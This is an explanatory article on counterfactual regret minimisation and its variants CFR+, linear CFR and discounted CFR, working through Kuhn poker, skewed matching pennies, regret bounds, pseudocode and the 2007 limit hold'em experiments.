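# Counterfactual regret minimisation, CFR+, linear CFR and discounted CFR: how they weight regrets and average strategies

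## Games with hidden information, regret, and why averages approach equilibrium

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) is a method for computing near-optimal strategies in two-player games where each player knows things the other does not. Poker is the usual test case, and auctions, negotiations and security problems share its structure. A program running CFR plays the game against itself many times. At every decision point it keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better each action would have done than the strategy it used, and it shifts its play towards the actions that would have done better. Its output is the average of all the strategies it played. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced the method and used it on simplified versions of poker with 10¹² game states, a hundred times more than earlier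 methods could handle. CFR+ (2014), linear CFR and discounted CFR (both 2018) keep this scheme but change how much old regrets count, what happens to negative ones, and how much each round of play contributes to the average.

Those changes make sense only once it is clear why the average of many flawed strategies should be a good strategy at all.

### A small game: Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is a toy game that the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950. The deck has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player antes 1 chip and receives one card, and the third card stays face down. Player one checks or bets 1 chip. If player one checks, player two may also check or bet 1 chip. A player facing a bet must either call it or fold and give up the pot. If both players check or a bet is called, the higher card wins. The winner gains 2 chips from the loser if a bet was called and 1 chip otherwise.

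Such a game is naturally drawn as a tree. Chance picks one of six equally likely deals at the root. Each deal leads to four states in which a player must act and five ways for the hand to end, so the tree has 24 decision states and 30 endings. Players cannot see each other's cards, so player one, holding the queen, cannot tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king. An information set is the collection of all game states that the player to move cannot tell apart, and the player must use the same strategy in all of them. Kuhn poker has twelve information sets, six for each player, with two states in each.

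A player's strategy assigns probabilities to the available actions at each of that player's information sets, and a strategy profile is a pair of strategies, one per player. The theory assumes perfect recall, meaning players never forget their own earlier actions or anything they have observed.

A state's reach probability is the product of the probabilities of all the actions leading to it, including those of chance. It splits into the player's own part and the part of the opponent and chance. Suppose player one holds the queen and checks, and player two then bets. If player two always bets the king and bluffs with the jack one time in three, the opponent and chance contribute 1/6 × 1 = 1/6 to the state with the king and 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18 to the state with the jack. Player two is therefore three times as likely to hold the king, so calling wins 2 a quarter of the time and loses 2 otherwise.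 The expected result is −1, the same as folding. This bluffing rate is player two's equilibrium strategy, and it makes player one indifferent between calling and folding with the queen. How often player one checks a queen does not affect the comparison, because that probability multiplies the reach probabilities of both states equally. Perfect recall guarantees that a player's own part of the reach probability is the same for every state in one of that player's information sets.

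The same quantity matters for averaging. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, warned against averaging strategies separately at each decision point. For example, a player may have to make two particular choices to reach a state. One strategy makes each choice with probability 0.8 and reaches the state with probability 0.64, while another makes each with probability 0.2 and reaches it with probability 0.04. A player who tosses a fair coin to pick between the two strategies reaches the state with probability 0.34. Averaging each decision separately gives 0.5 both times, so the player reaches the state with probability 0.25 instead. "Average strategy" therefore always means an average that weights each strategy at an information set by the player's own probability of reaching that set. In the example, the first decision stays at 0.5 and the second becomes (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2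 × 0.2)/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.68, so the player reaches the state with probability 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34, the same as with the coin toss.

### Equilibrium and exploitability

A best response to a strategy is one that earns the most against it. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing alone. In an ε-equilibrium, neither can gain more than ε this way. Equilibrium is especially well justified in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because each player's equilibrium strategy guarantees a fixed amount, the value of the game, against any opponent. In Kuhn poker, the value is −1/18 chip per hand for player one and +1/18 for player two. In games with three or more players, equilibrium strategies do not in general provide such a guarantee.

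Exploitability is the amount that a strategy profile loses to best responses. It is zero at equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Published figures follow two conventions that differ by a factor of two. Burch, Moravcik and Schmid (2018), in *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates*, add up what both players could gain by deviating, while Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, take the average over the two players. Schmid's thesis uses both and calls the sum NashConv. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, define exploitability for a single strategy as how much less it earns against a best response than an equilibrium strategy would.

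In poker the usual unit is mbb/g, thousandths of a big blind per game. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. Zinkevich and colleagues used thousandths of a small bet, which is the same amount in limit hold'em. On this scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750 units per hand, and a player who is 10 units per hand better than an opponent needs more than a million hands to be 95 per cent certain of finishing ahead.

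### From regret to equilibrium

Regret compares what a player earned with what some alternative would have earned in hindsight. Suppose a player chooses among the actions in a set A on iterations 1 to T. On iteration t each action a has a value vₜ(a), and the player uses probabilities σₜ(a). The instantaneous regret of a is its value minus the expected value of the strategy actually used:

rₜ(a) = vₜ(a) − Σ σₜ(b) vₜ(b), summed over all actions b.

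Adding these up over the iterations gives the cumulative regret R_T(a). The player's external regret is the largest cumulative regret of any action. It measures how much better the player would have done by choosing the best single action every time, and does not cover alternatives that switch between actions.

Narrow as it is, the measure suffices for equilibrium in zero-sum games. Let u(x, y) be player one's expected payoff when player one uses x and player two uses y, so that player two receives −u(x, y). The players use xₜ and yₜ on iteration t. Write x̄ and ȳ for their average strategies, ū for the average payoff to player one, and ε₁ and ε₂ for the two external regrets divided by T. Expected payoff is linear in each player's strategy, so playing a fixed x against every yₜ in turn earns the same on average as playing x against ȳ. Hence

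ε₁ = max over x of u(x, ȳ) − ū

ε₂ = ū − min over y of u(x̄, y)

and adding the two lines cancels ū:

ε₁ + ε₂ = max over x of u(x, ȳ) − min over y of u(x̄, y).

The right-hand side is the exploitability of the average profile (x̄, ȳ), defined here as a sum over players. If both average regrets are at most ε, the averages form a 2ε-equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain more than 2ε by deviating. Zinkevich and colleagues treated this result as well known in 2007. Burch and colleagues write each player's regret against the opponent's average strategy, which gives a short proof.

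The proof covers only the average strategies. The current strategy, the one in use on a given iteration, may be bad however long the run lasts. The proof also relies on ū cancelling, which happens only because both regrets are computed from the same pairs (xₜ, yₜ). This is true when the players update simultaneously but not when they take turns, so alternating updates need a separate theorem.

The proof also holds with unequal weights. Each iteration t gets a positive weight wₜ, which multiplies its instantaneous regrets and its strategies in the averages x̄ and ȳ, and the sums are divided by the total weight instead of by T. Brown and Sandholm use this version, from their earlier work of 2014, to justify discounting. It requires regrets and averages to have the same weights for both players. An algorithm that stores equally weighted regrets but outputs an average weighted towards later iterations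 gets no guarantee from this argument and needs a separate proof.

### Regret matching

What remains is a rule that keeps regret small. Regret matching plays each action in proportion to the positive part of its cumulative regret:

σₜ₊₁(a) = Rₜ(a)⁺ / Σ Rₜ(b)⁺, where z⁺ means the larger of z and 0.

The player chooses each action with probability proportional to its cumulative regret, counting negative regret as zero. An action with regret 6 therefore gets twice the probability of one with regret 3. If no action has positive regret, the player chooses uniformly at random.

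Regret matching derives from Blackwell (1956), *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, which studies repeated games whose payoffs are lists of numbers and in which a player tries to steer the average list into a chosen region. Regret matching results when the list contains the regrets of all actions and the region is the set of lists with no entry above zero. The name comes from Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*. Their main procedure measures regret separately for the occasions on which the player chose each particular action, and it gives the player some inertia. The plain formula above, which CFR uses, appears later in the same paper as a particularly simple way to do at least as well in the long run as any constant action. Practitioners like it partly because it has no parameter to tune, whereas Hedge, a popular alternative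 that weights actions exponentially by their regret, needs a learning rate.

A short calculation bounds the regret by tracking the potential Φₜ, the sum over actions of (Rₜ(a)⁺)². Let L be the largest possible difference between the values of two actions on any iteration. Tammelin and colleagues wrote out the argument for a close relative of regret matching, and the same steps work here.

1. Adding rₜ(a) to a cumulative regret and then taking the positive part gives a number no larger in size than Rₜ₋₁(a)⁺ + rₜ(a). So Φₜ is at most the sum of the squares of these quantities.
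2. Expanding the squares gives Φₜ₋₁, plus twice the sum of Rₜ₋₁(a)⁺ rₜ(a), plus the sum of rₜ(a)².
3. The middle sum is zero. The positive regrets are proportional to the probabilities σₜ(a), and instantaneous regrets weighted by those probabilities always average to zero, since a strategy has no regret against itself. If no regret is positive, every term in the sum vanishes anyway.
4. Each rₜ(a) is at most L in size, so the last sum is at most |A|L², where |A| is the number of actions.

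The potential therefore grows by at most |A|L² per iteration and cannot exceed |A|L²T after T of them. The square of the largest positive regret is one of its terms, so

R_T(a) ≤ L√(|A|T) for every action a.

*Blackwell Approachability and Regret Matching* (Kroer, 2020) illustrates step 3 geometrically. The rule picks the one mixture that makes the next regret vector perpendicular to the vector of current positive regrets, whatever values the opponent produces. When each step is perpendicular to the current vector, the vector's length grows only as the square root of the number of steps.

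Dividing the regret bound by T shows that the average regret is at most L√|A|/√T. This bound tends to zero as T grows, and so does the exploitability of the average strategies, but halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many iterations. Schmid notes that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate against an adversary who picks the values to maximise regret. In self-play, the opponent is another copy of the same rule and does not pick values this way, so convergence can be faster.

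### Matching pennies by hand

Tammelin and colleagues included a skewed version of matching pennies among their test games. Both players secretly choose heads or tails. The row player wins 1 if both choose heads, wins 4 if both choose tails, and loses 2 if they differ. Let p and q be the row and column players' probabilities of choosing heads. The row player's expected payoff is 3q − 2 from heads and 4 − 6q from tails. These are equal at q = 2/3, and the same reasoning for the column player gives p = 2/3. The value of the game at this equilibrium is 0.

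Schmid uses the same payoffs to show that average strategies do not approach equilibrium under every learning rule. If each player makes the best response to the other's last choice, play cycles through the four combinations of heads and tails, and both averages tend to 1/2, which is not the equilibrium.

Regret matching, with simultaneous updates, starts as follows.

In iteration 1 there are no regrets yet, so both players choose heads and tails with probability 1/2 each. For the row player, heads is worth −0.5, tails is worth 1 and the mixture is worth 0.25, so the regrets are −0.75 for heads and +0.75 for tails. The column player's regrets are +0.75 for heads and −0.75 for tails.

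*Iteration 2.* Each player has only one positive regret, so the row player chooses tails with certainty and the column player chooses heads. The row player loses 2. Heads would have won 1, so the row player's cumulative regret for heads rises by 3 to 2.25, while the regret for tails stays at 0.75. The column player wins 2. Tails would have lost 4, so the column player's cumulative regret for tails falls by 6 to −6.75, while the regret for heads stays at 0.75.

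In iteration 3, the row player chooses heads with probability 2.25/3 = 0.75, and the column player chooses heads again. The cumulative regrets become 3 and −1.5 for the row player, and 0.75 and −6 for the column player.

Continuing in the same way gives these figures, with exploitability summed over the players:

| Iteration | Current p, q | Average p, q | Exploitability, current | Exploitability, average |
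|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.00, 1.00 | 0.25, 0.75 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.75, 1.00 | 0.42, 0.83 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.34, 0.00 | 0.76, 0.57 | 4.97 | 1.14 |
| 50 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.68, 0.60 | 6.00 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.69, 0.71 | 6.00 | 0.30 |

After a hundred iterations, the current strategies have an exploitability of 6, the highest possible in this game. The averages have approached 2/3, though slowly and with some overshooting. We can check the theorem using the values after iteration 3, when the largest cumulative regrets are 3 and 0.75, and (3 + 0.75)/3 is 1.25, the exploitability in the table.

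The square-root bound is very loose here. With L = 6 and two actions, it limits each player's cumulative regret to 84.9 after a hundred iterations, while the actual figures are about 15.1 and 14.7.

Negative regrets cause part of the slowness. By iteration 21, the column player's accumulated regret for tails has fallen to about −35. Tails is the better reply from iteration 22, but the column player keeps choosing heads through iteration 34 because the accumulated regret for tails must first rise above zero.

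The first three iterations also show what happens when the weights do not match. If the players weight iteration t by t in the average but weight the regrets equally, the averages become p = 0.46 and q = 0.92. Their exploitability is 1.375, more than the 1.25 calculated from the equally weighted regrets. Weighting the regrets by t as well gives 7.5/6 for the row player and 0.75/6 for the column player, which add up to exactly 1.375. Favouring later iterations does not necessarily improve the average, and over these three it makes the average worse.

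Matching pennies has one decision per player, so each player needs to store only two regrets. Applied directly to a game tree, regret matching would need a regret for every complete plan of action. In Kuhn poker, each player has 2⁶ = 64 such plans. The number of plans grows exponentially with the number of information sets, and limit Texas hold'em has more than 10¹⁴ information sets. CFR avoids this by storing separate regrets at each information set.

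## CFR in 2007: regret matching at every information set

Before 2007, the standard way to solve a game with hidden information was linear programming, which maximises a linear expression under linear constraints. The equilibrium problem can be written compactly in this form, with one variable for each sequence of a player's own actions. The program's size grows only in proportion to the number of game states, but solvers needed several orders of magnitude more memory than the game itself. Poker researchers therefore shrank two-player limit Texas hold'em from just under 10¹⁸ states to around 10⁷ before solving it. Newer iterative methods had reached 10¹⁰ states. One of them, Geoffrey Gordon's Lagrangian Hedging, also minimises regret but has to solve a computationally demanding quadratic program on every iteration.

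Regret matching needs no solver, but applying it to a whole game requires an exponentially long list of plans. Zinkevich and colleagues avoided this list by splitting the regret by information set, so that the rule can be applied at each one independently.

### Counterfactual value and regret

Splitting the regret requires a way to value an action at a single information set. Let I be an information set of one player and a an action available there. The counterfactual value of a is

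v(I, a) = Σ π₋(h) × u(h, a), summed over the states h in I.

Here π₋(h) is the opponent's and chance's contribution to the probability of reaching h, and u(h, a) is the player's expected payoff from taking a at h if everyone follows the current strategies afterwards. The value is called counterfactual because it leaves out the player's own contribution to the reach probability, as if the player had always chosen the actions that lead to I.

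The instantaneous regret rₜ(I, a) and the cumulative regret R_T(I, a) have the same formulas as in a game with one decision, but use counterfactual values. Zinkevich and colleagues call the largest cumulative regret of any action at I, divided by T, the immediate counterfactual regret. It measures only the effect of changing the action at I, with later play unchanged.

On the first iteration of CFR in Kuhn poker, both players act uniformly at random. If player two holds the queen and faces a bet, player one has either the jack or the king. Chance deals each of these combinations with probability 1/6 and player one bets half the time, so each state has an opponent-and-chance reach probability of 1/12. Calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king, so its counterfactual value is 2/12 − 2/12 = 0. Folding loses 1 in both states, so its value is −1/6. The uniform strategy is worth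 −1/12, which gives regrets of +1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding. On iteration 2, regret matching therefore makes player two call every time, whereas in equilibrium player two calls one time in three.

The second iteration shows why the regrets and the average need different reach probabilities. After uniform play, player one's regrets favour betting with all three cards, so on iteration 2 player one never checks. Player one therefore has zero probability of reaching the information set where player one has checked a queen and player two has bet. If that probability multiplied the regrets there, they would stop changing, and player one could never learn that better play after a check would make checking worthwhile. With counterfactual values the regrets keep changing, because player two would still bet if player one checked. The average strategy, however, has to reproduce the mixture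 of player one's strategies, and the iteration 2 strategy never checks, so it gets zero weight in the average at this information set.

The reverse happens at player two's decisions after a check. Player one never checks on iteration 2, so the regrets there stay the same, but player two's own reach probability is 1, so the iteration gets full weight in the average strategy.

### The decomposition theorem

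Small regrets at single decisions would be of little use if they could still add up to a large regret for the game as a whole. The central theorem of the 2007 paper rules this out. A player's total regret is at most the sum, over that player's information sets, of the positive part of the largest cumulative counterfactual regret:

R_T ≤ Σ max over a of R_T(I, a)⁺, summed over the player's information sets I.

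The proof works backwards from the end of the game. It uses the full regret of an information set, which is the most the player could have gained in hindsight by changing strategy there and at all their later decisions.

1. At a player's last decision on any path there is nothing later to change, so the full regret is just the largest cumulative regret at that information set.
2. Further up, a new plan starts with some action a at I and may then differ from the old play at later decisions. Its gain is the gain from a with later play unchanged, which is at most the largest R_T(I, a), plus the gain from the later changes.
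3. The later gain is at most the sum of the full regrets at the player's next information sets after a. The weights match because the opponent-and-chance reach probability of I, multiplied by the probability that opponent and chance then lead play to the next set, is the reach probability of that next set. The player's own probability of choosing a does not enter.
4. Setting negative terms to zero and adding the sets that follow other actions can only raise the total. Perfect recall ensures that no information set follows two different actions at I, so nothing counts twice.

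Repeating the argument up the game tree to the player's first decision gives the theorem. If chance or the opponent moves first, the proof adds a dummy decision at the top of the tree, where the player has only one action.

In the first iteration of Kuhn poker, player two's total regret equals the sum of the positive regrets at player two's six information sets. Both are 13/24 of a chip, which is how much more player two could have earned against uniform play than the uniform strategy did. Player two acts only once per hand, so all six improvements are possible together. Player one's total regret is 9/24, but the positive regrets add up to 19/24. Part of that sum comes from better play after a check, which gains nothing in a hand where player one bets.

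The theorem also works with learning rules other than regret matching. *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability* (2020) gives the general form, in which any learning rule can run at each decision point, and the total regret grows no faster than √T if every local regret does. *Alternative Function Approximation Parameterizations for Solving Games* (D'Orazio, Morrill and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as a network of simple regret minimisers and compares regret matching with Hedge. The bound for Hedge grows with the logarithm of the number of actions, while the bound for regret matching grows with the square root of that number. *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* (2026) still relies on the same decomposition into local regrets.

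### How many iterations the theory asks for

Let Δ be the difference between a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. Counterfactual values at one information set cannot differ by more than Δ, because the reach probabilities of its states add up to at most 1. The regret-matching bound then limits each local regret to Δ√(|A|T), where |A| is the largest number of actions at any decision. Adding up over a player's |I| information sets and dividing by T gives

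average regret ≤ Δ |I| √|A| / √T.

To guarantee an average regret of ε, the player needs Δ²|I|²|A|/ε² iterations.

In Kuhn poker, payoffs range from −2 to 2 and each player has six information sets with two actions each. By this formula, guaranteeing an average regret of at most 0.01 chips takes 11.5 million iterations. For large games, the bound is too loose to be useful in practice. In a poker game with 57 million information sets, roughly half of them belonging to each player, the bound would still be about 50,000 small bets per hand after two billion full iterations, although payoffs span only 48 small bets.

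Much of the looseness in the bound comes from treating every information set as if play were certain to reach it. Zinkevich and colleagues derived a tighter bound for poker. Players see all the betting, so the information sets that share a betting sequence differ only in the cards, and the probabilities that chance deals those cards add up to 1. The bound can therefore count betting sequences instead of information sets. In Kuhn poker, player one acts after only two betting sequences, and the number of iterations required for 0.01 chip drops to 1.28 million. Dividing the cards more finely does not raise this bound, though each iteration then takes more computation.

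*Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* (Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues, 2009) improved the bound for games in general by replacing |I| with M. If a player's information sets are grouped by the player's own earlier actions, M is the sum of the square roots of the group sizes. It lies between √|I| and |I|. Player two in Kuhn poker has six information sets and has taken no earlier action at any of them, so M is √6, or about 2.4. Gibson, Burch and colleagues tightened the bound again in 2012. None of these changes affects the 1/√T rate.

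### The algorithm

CFR keeps two tables, each with one number for every action at every information set. R holds cumulative regrets, and S holds the sum from which the average strategy comes. Both start at zero. One iteration, with both players updating simultaneously, runs as follows:

```
ITERATION
  for every information set I:
      σ(I) ← regret matching applied to R(I, ·)
  WALK(root, 1, 1, 1)

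WALK(h, p1, p2, pc)
  # p1, p2, pc: reach probability of h due to
  # player 1, player 2 and chance
  if the game ends at h:
      return player 1's payoff
  if chance acts at h:
      return Σ over outcomes c of
          P(c) × WALK(hc, p1, p2, pc × P(c))
  i ← player acting at h
  I ← information set containing h
  for each action a:
      u(a) ← WALK(ha, ...) with p_i multiplied by σ(I, a)
  u ← Σ σ(I, a) × u(a)
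  for each action a:
      if i = 1:
          R(I, a) ← R(I, a) + p2 × pc × (u(a) − u)
          S(I, a) ← S(I, a) + p1 × σ(I, a)
      if i = 2:
          R(I, a) ← R(I, a) + p1 × pc × (u − u(a))
          S(I, a) ← S(I, a) + p2 × σ(I, a)
  return u
```

Reach probabilities travel down the tree and payoffs travel back up, so a single pass updates every information set. The signs are reversed for player two because the walk returns player one's payoffs. The walk adds a player's contribution to S once for every state in the information set. This multiplies all the entries at that set by the same number and does not affect the result. After the last iteration, the program divides each entry of S by the total at its information set:

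σ̄(I, a) = S(I, a) / Σ S(I, b), summed over all actions b.

The tables for Kuhn poker hold 48 numbers in total. Memory grows with the number of information sets, but each iteration takes time proportional to the size of the whole tree. Lanctot and colleagues called this version "vanilla CFR" to distinguish it from versions that visit only part of the tree on each iteration.

### Why the average is the output

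Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, call it the most common misunderstanding of CFR that the final strategy approaches equilibrium. Player two's decision with the queen shows what happens instead. Running the algorithm above on Kuhn poker gives these probabilities of calling a bet:

| Iteration | Current strategy | Average strategy |
|---|---|---|
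| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| 29 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 31 | 0.97 | 0.33 |

Player two has no earlier action in the hand, so player two's own reach probability is always 1 and the average strategy is a plain mean of the current strategies.

Player two calls every bet from iteration 2 to iteration 9. In response, player one stops bluffing with the jack from iteration 4. A bet now means that player one has the king, so calling loses 2 while folding loses only 1. But the cumulative regret for folding is −0.48 by then, and player two keeps calling until it rises above zero. From iteration 11 to iteration 29, player two folds every time, which makes bluffing profitable again. Player one resumes bluffing on iteration 24, and by iteration 31 player two is calling 97 per cent of the time.

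If a player always calls, the opponent has no reason to bluff, but if the player always folds, the opponent can profitably bluff with every jack. The current strategy keeps swinging between these two mistakes. The average calling probability comes close to the equilibrium value of one third on iteration 31. It will overshoot again, but iteration t can change it by at most 1/t.

### The poker experiments

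Zinkevich and colleagues tested CFR on two-player limit Texas hold'em. The full game was too large to solve directly, so they built an abstraction, a smaller game that treats similar hands as identical. They kept all the betting and sorted the players' cards into ten equal buckets by a measure of hand strength that favours hands with potential to improve. In each later round, they divided every bucket into ten again. The resulting game had about 1.65 × 10¹² states and 5.73 × 10⁷ information sets.

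On each iteration, they drew one sequence of buckets for the two players at random and updated only the parts of the game tree consistent with it, which contained 18,496 states and 6,378 information sets. A full pass would have visited about ninety million times as many states. By their analysis, sampling required Y times as many iterations but reduced the computation per iteration by a factor of nearly Y², where Y is the number of card classes in the last round, here 10,000. One processor core ran about 750 iterations a second, and four processors ran about 1,700.

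After 200 million iterations, in less than two days, the average strategy was exploitable by less than 13 mbb/g within the abstraction. The program had by then visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average. After two billion iterations, which took just under 14 days on four processors, exploitability was 2.2 mbb/g. They also solved three smaller abstractions:

| Buckets per round | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Iterations (millions) | Hours | Game states (billions) |
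|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 | 100 | 33 | 6.45 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 200 | 75 | 27.7 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 750 | 261 | 276 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2,000 | 326 (four processors) | 1,646 |

The larger games ended with lower exploitability because they ran for longer. The exploitability curves for five, eight and ten buckets almost coincided when plotted against the number of iterations per information set. The number of iterations needed therefore grew in proportion to the number of information sets, whereas the general bound allows it to grow with the square of that number. The time per iteration hardly changed with the size of the abstraction.

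These exploitability figures apply inside the abstract game, where the opponent also cannot tell apart two hands in the same bucket. An opponent in real poker can tell them apart, and might win far more. Computing a best response in the full game was impractical in 2007. In 2011, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues published a method for doing so that can often avoid walking the whole tree, in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*.

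Zinkevich and colleagues relied on matches in the full game instead. The ten-bucket program beat the eight-bucket one by 6 mbb/g, the six-bucket one by 14 and the five-bucket one by 20, with a margin of error of about 2. It also beat PsOpti4, part of the program that had won the 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition, by 55. The eight-bucket program beat all four programs from the bankroll part of that competition by an average of 385 mbb/g, compared with 336 for S2298, an earlier equilibrium program. These matches are good evidence that solving larger abstractions produced stronger players, but they do not compare CFR with another algorithm on the same game or test the full-tree version.

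### Equal weight for every iteration

CFR gives every iteration the same weight in the regrets, and the average strategy differs only in also weighting by the player's own reach probability. This makes the theory simple, because the link between regret and equilibrium holds directly when regrets and averages share the same weights. The 2007 program stored average regrets instead of sums, which leads to identical play because regret matching depends only on the ratios between regrets. After T iterations, each iteration accounts for 1/T of the average regret, including the first, in which both players acted at random.

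Early mistakes therefore fade only as new iterations outnumber them. In the Kuhn poker run, player two's calling probabilities sum to 8.5 over the first nine iterations. Player two almost always folds after that, but the average calling probability doesn't fall below one third until iteration 27.

CFR sets no lower limit on cumulative regret. If an action does worse than the current strategy by the same amount on every iteration, its cumulative regret falls by that amount each time. Brown and Sandholm note that under CFR the regrets of actions that are worse than some alternative in every equilibrium tend to minus infinity. This does no harm while the action stays bad, and a program can save time by skipping such actions for a while. But if the action becomes good, as in matching pennies, CFR can take many iterations to start playing it again.

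For example, when player one holds the jack, bluffing keeps losing while player two calls with the queen, and its cumulative regret is −2.13 by iteration 10. From iteration 11, player two folds the queen and bluffing does better than checking, but each iteration adds only 1/6 to the regret. Player one needs thirteen iterations to bring the regret above zero before bluffing again. The delay would have been longer if bluffing had been losing for more iterations.

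## CFR+ in 2014 and 2015: clipping negative regrets and averaging linearly

In July 2014 Oskari Tammelin, a programmer with no university affiliation, posted a short technical report, *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*. CFR+ removes the delay that negative regrets cause by resetting every negative regret to zero after each update. The report contained no proofs, but in its experiments CFR+ converged more than ten times as fast as CFR. By January 2015 Tammelin and three researchers at the University of Alberta had used CFR+ to solve two-player limit Texas hold'em without abstraction. The proofs followed later that year.

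### Four changes to CFR

For every action at every information set, CFR+ stores a number Q in place of the cumulative regret R. Q starts at zero and changes on each iteration by the rule

Qₜ(I, a) = max(Qₜ₋₁(I, a) + rₜ(I, a), 0),

where rₜ is the same instantaneous regret as in CFR. On the next iteration the player chooses each action in proportion to its Q, or uniformly if every Q is zero. This rule is regret matching+ (RM+), and the resetting to zero is clipping.

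CFR+ also weights the average strategy towards later iterations, updates the players in turn instead of together, and walks the whole tree on every iteration, whereas most CFR programs of the time sampled parts of it. One iteration runs as follows:

```
ITERATION t
  for i in (1, 2):
      for every information set I of both players:
          σ(I, a) ← Q(I, a) / Σ Q(I, b),
                    or uniform if every Q(I, b) is 0
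      walk the whole tree to find, for every I of player i:
          r(I, a), the instantaneous regret of each action
          p(I), player i's own probability of reaching I
      for every I of player i and every action a:
          S(I, a) ← S(I, a) + w(t) × p(I) × σ(I, a)
          Q(I, a) ← max(Q(I, a) + r(I, a), 0)
```

In the 2014 version, the iteration weight w(t) was max(t − d, 0), where the delay d is the number of early iterations that the average leaves out. The version that Tammelin and colleagues analysed in 2015 has no delay, so iteration t gets weight t. After 100 iterations, the first iteration then makes up 1/5050 of the average instead of 1/100, and the last fifty make up about three quarters of it. In the Kuhn poker run under CFR, player two called too often for the first nine iterations, which still made up a third of the average on iteration 27. With linear weights,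 they would have made up 12 per cent.

According to *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026), a program that already runs CFR needs only one more statement to clip its regrets. That statement must run after the program adds up the contributions of all the states in an information set. The CFR walk shown earlier adds to R one state at a time, so clipping inside it would give wrong answers. For example, when player two holds the queen and faces a bet on the first iteration of Kuhn poker, the state with the jack contributes −1/8 to the regret for folding and the state with the king contributes +1/24. Clipping turns their total, −1/12, into 0. Clipping after each state would leave +1/24 if the jack came first, and player two would then fold a third of the time instead of never. Tammelin's program avoids the problem by handling all of a player's possible hands together as a vector.

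### What clipping adds to regret matching

Regret matching already ignores negative regrets when choosing an action, so clipping changes nothing on the iteration after a regret falls below zero. It makes a difference only once the action starts to do well again.

Suppose an action has a cumulative regret of −100 and then starts to beat the current strategy by 1 on every iteration. Under regret matching, the player doesn't use the action for about 100 iterations, until its regret rises above zero. Under RM+, the stored value is 0 instead of −100, so it rises to 1 after one good iteration and the player uses the action on the next. The first probability may be small because it depends on the other stored values. If the only other action has a value of 9, the new one gets a probability of 1/10. But the old action's lead doesn't keep growing during a long run of success, because an action played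 with certainty has zero instantaneous regret and its stored value stays the same.

The skewed game of matching pennies shows the difference within a few iterations. This table follows the column player's choice of tails, with both players updating simultaneously so that clipping is the only change:

| Iteration | Regret matching: probability of tails | Regret afterwards | RM+: probability of tails | Stored value afterwards |
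|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −6.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −6.00 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0 | −3.00 | 0.62 | 2.35 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.77 | 1.28 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 3.60 | 0.23 | 0 |

Tails becomes the better reply on iteration 3 in both runs. The column player uses it on iteration 4 with RM+, but not until iteration 7 with regret matching. After ten iterations, the equally weighted average strategies have an exploitability of 0.86 with RM+ and 1.14 with regret matching.

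Burch and colleagues proved that once any stored value at an information set is positive, at least one always will be, so clipping cannot return the player to uniform play there. Instantaneous regrets average to zero when weighted by the current strategy's probabilities. If one action in use has negative regret, another action in use must therefore have positive regret, and its stored value stays positive.

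Clipping discards information. If an action alternately loses 3 and gains 1, its cumulative regret keeps falling, but its clipped regret returns to 1 after every gain, so the player keeps trying a bad action. *Time and Space* (Burch, 2017), a doctoral thesis at the University of Alberta, gives this as one reason why CFR+ performs worse when sampling makes the values noisy.

### The clipped values still bound the regret

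Since Q is no longer the regret, the old guarantee does not carry over automatically. Tammelin and colleagues restored it in two steps.

Clipping can only raise a stored value, so Q changes on each iteration by at least the instantaneous regret:

Qₜ(a) − Qₜ₋₁(a) ≥ rₜ(a).

Q and R both start at zero, so adding up these changes gives Q_T(a) ≥ R_T(a). The stored value is therefore never below the true cumulative regret. In the RM+ run of matching pennies, the row player's stored value for heads after ten iterations is 6.94, while the true regret is 4.02.

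The second step bounds Q itself. The potential argument for regret matching still works, because clipping only makes the squared values smaller. With L again the largest possible difference between two action values, it gives

R_T(a) ≤ Q_T(a) ≤ L√(|A|T).

This is the same bound as for regret matching, so clipping does not worsen the worst-case guarantee, but the bound gives no reason to expect clipping to be faster.

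### Tracking regret

The 2015 paper offered a partial explanation for the speed, based on tracking regret, an older idea from online learning. Tracking regret compares a player with the best plan that may switch actions up to k − 1 times, and so divides the run into at most k segments with one action in each. External regret allows no switches.

For RM+, the tracking regret is at most

kL√(|A|T).

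The proof bounds the regret in each segment separately. If the plan uses action a from iteration s to iteration e, the regret for a within the segment is at most the change in its stored value, Qₑ(a) − Qₛ₋₁(a). Since the starting value cannot be negative, this change is at most Qₑ(a) ≤ L√(|A|T). Adding up the k segments gives the result. The argument fails for regret matching because the value at the start of a segment may be far below zero, so the regret within the segment can be much larger than the cumulative regret at its end.

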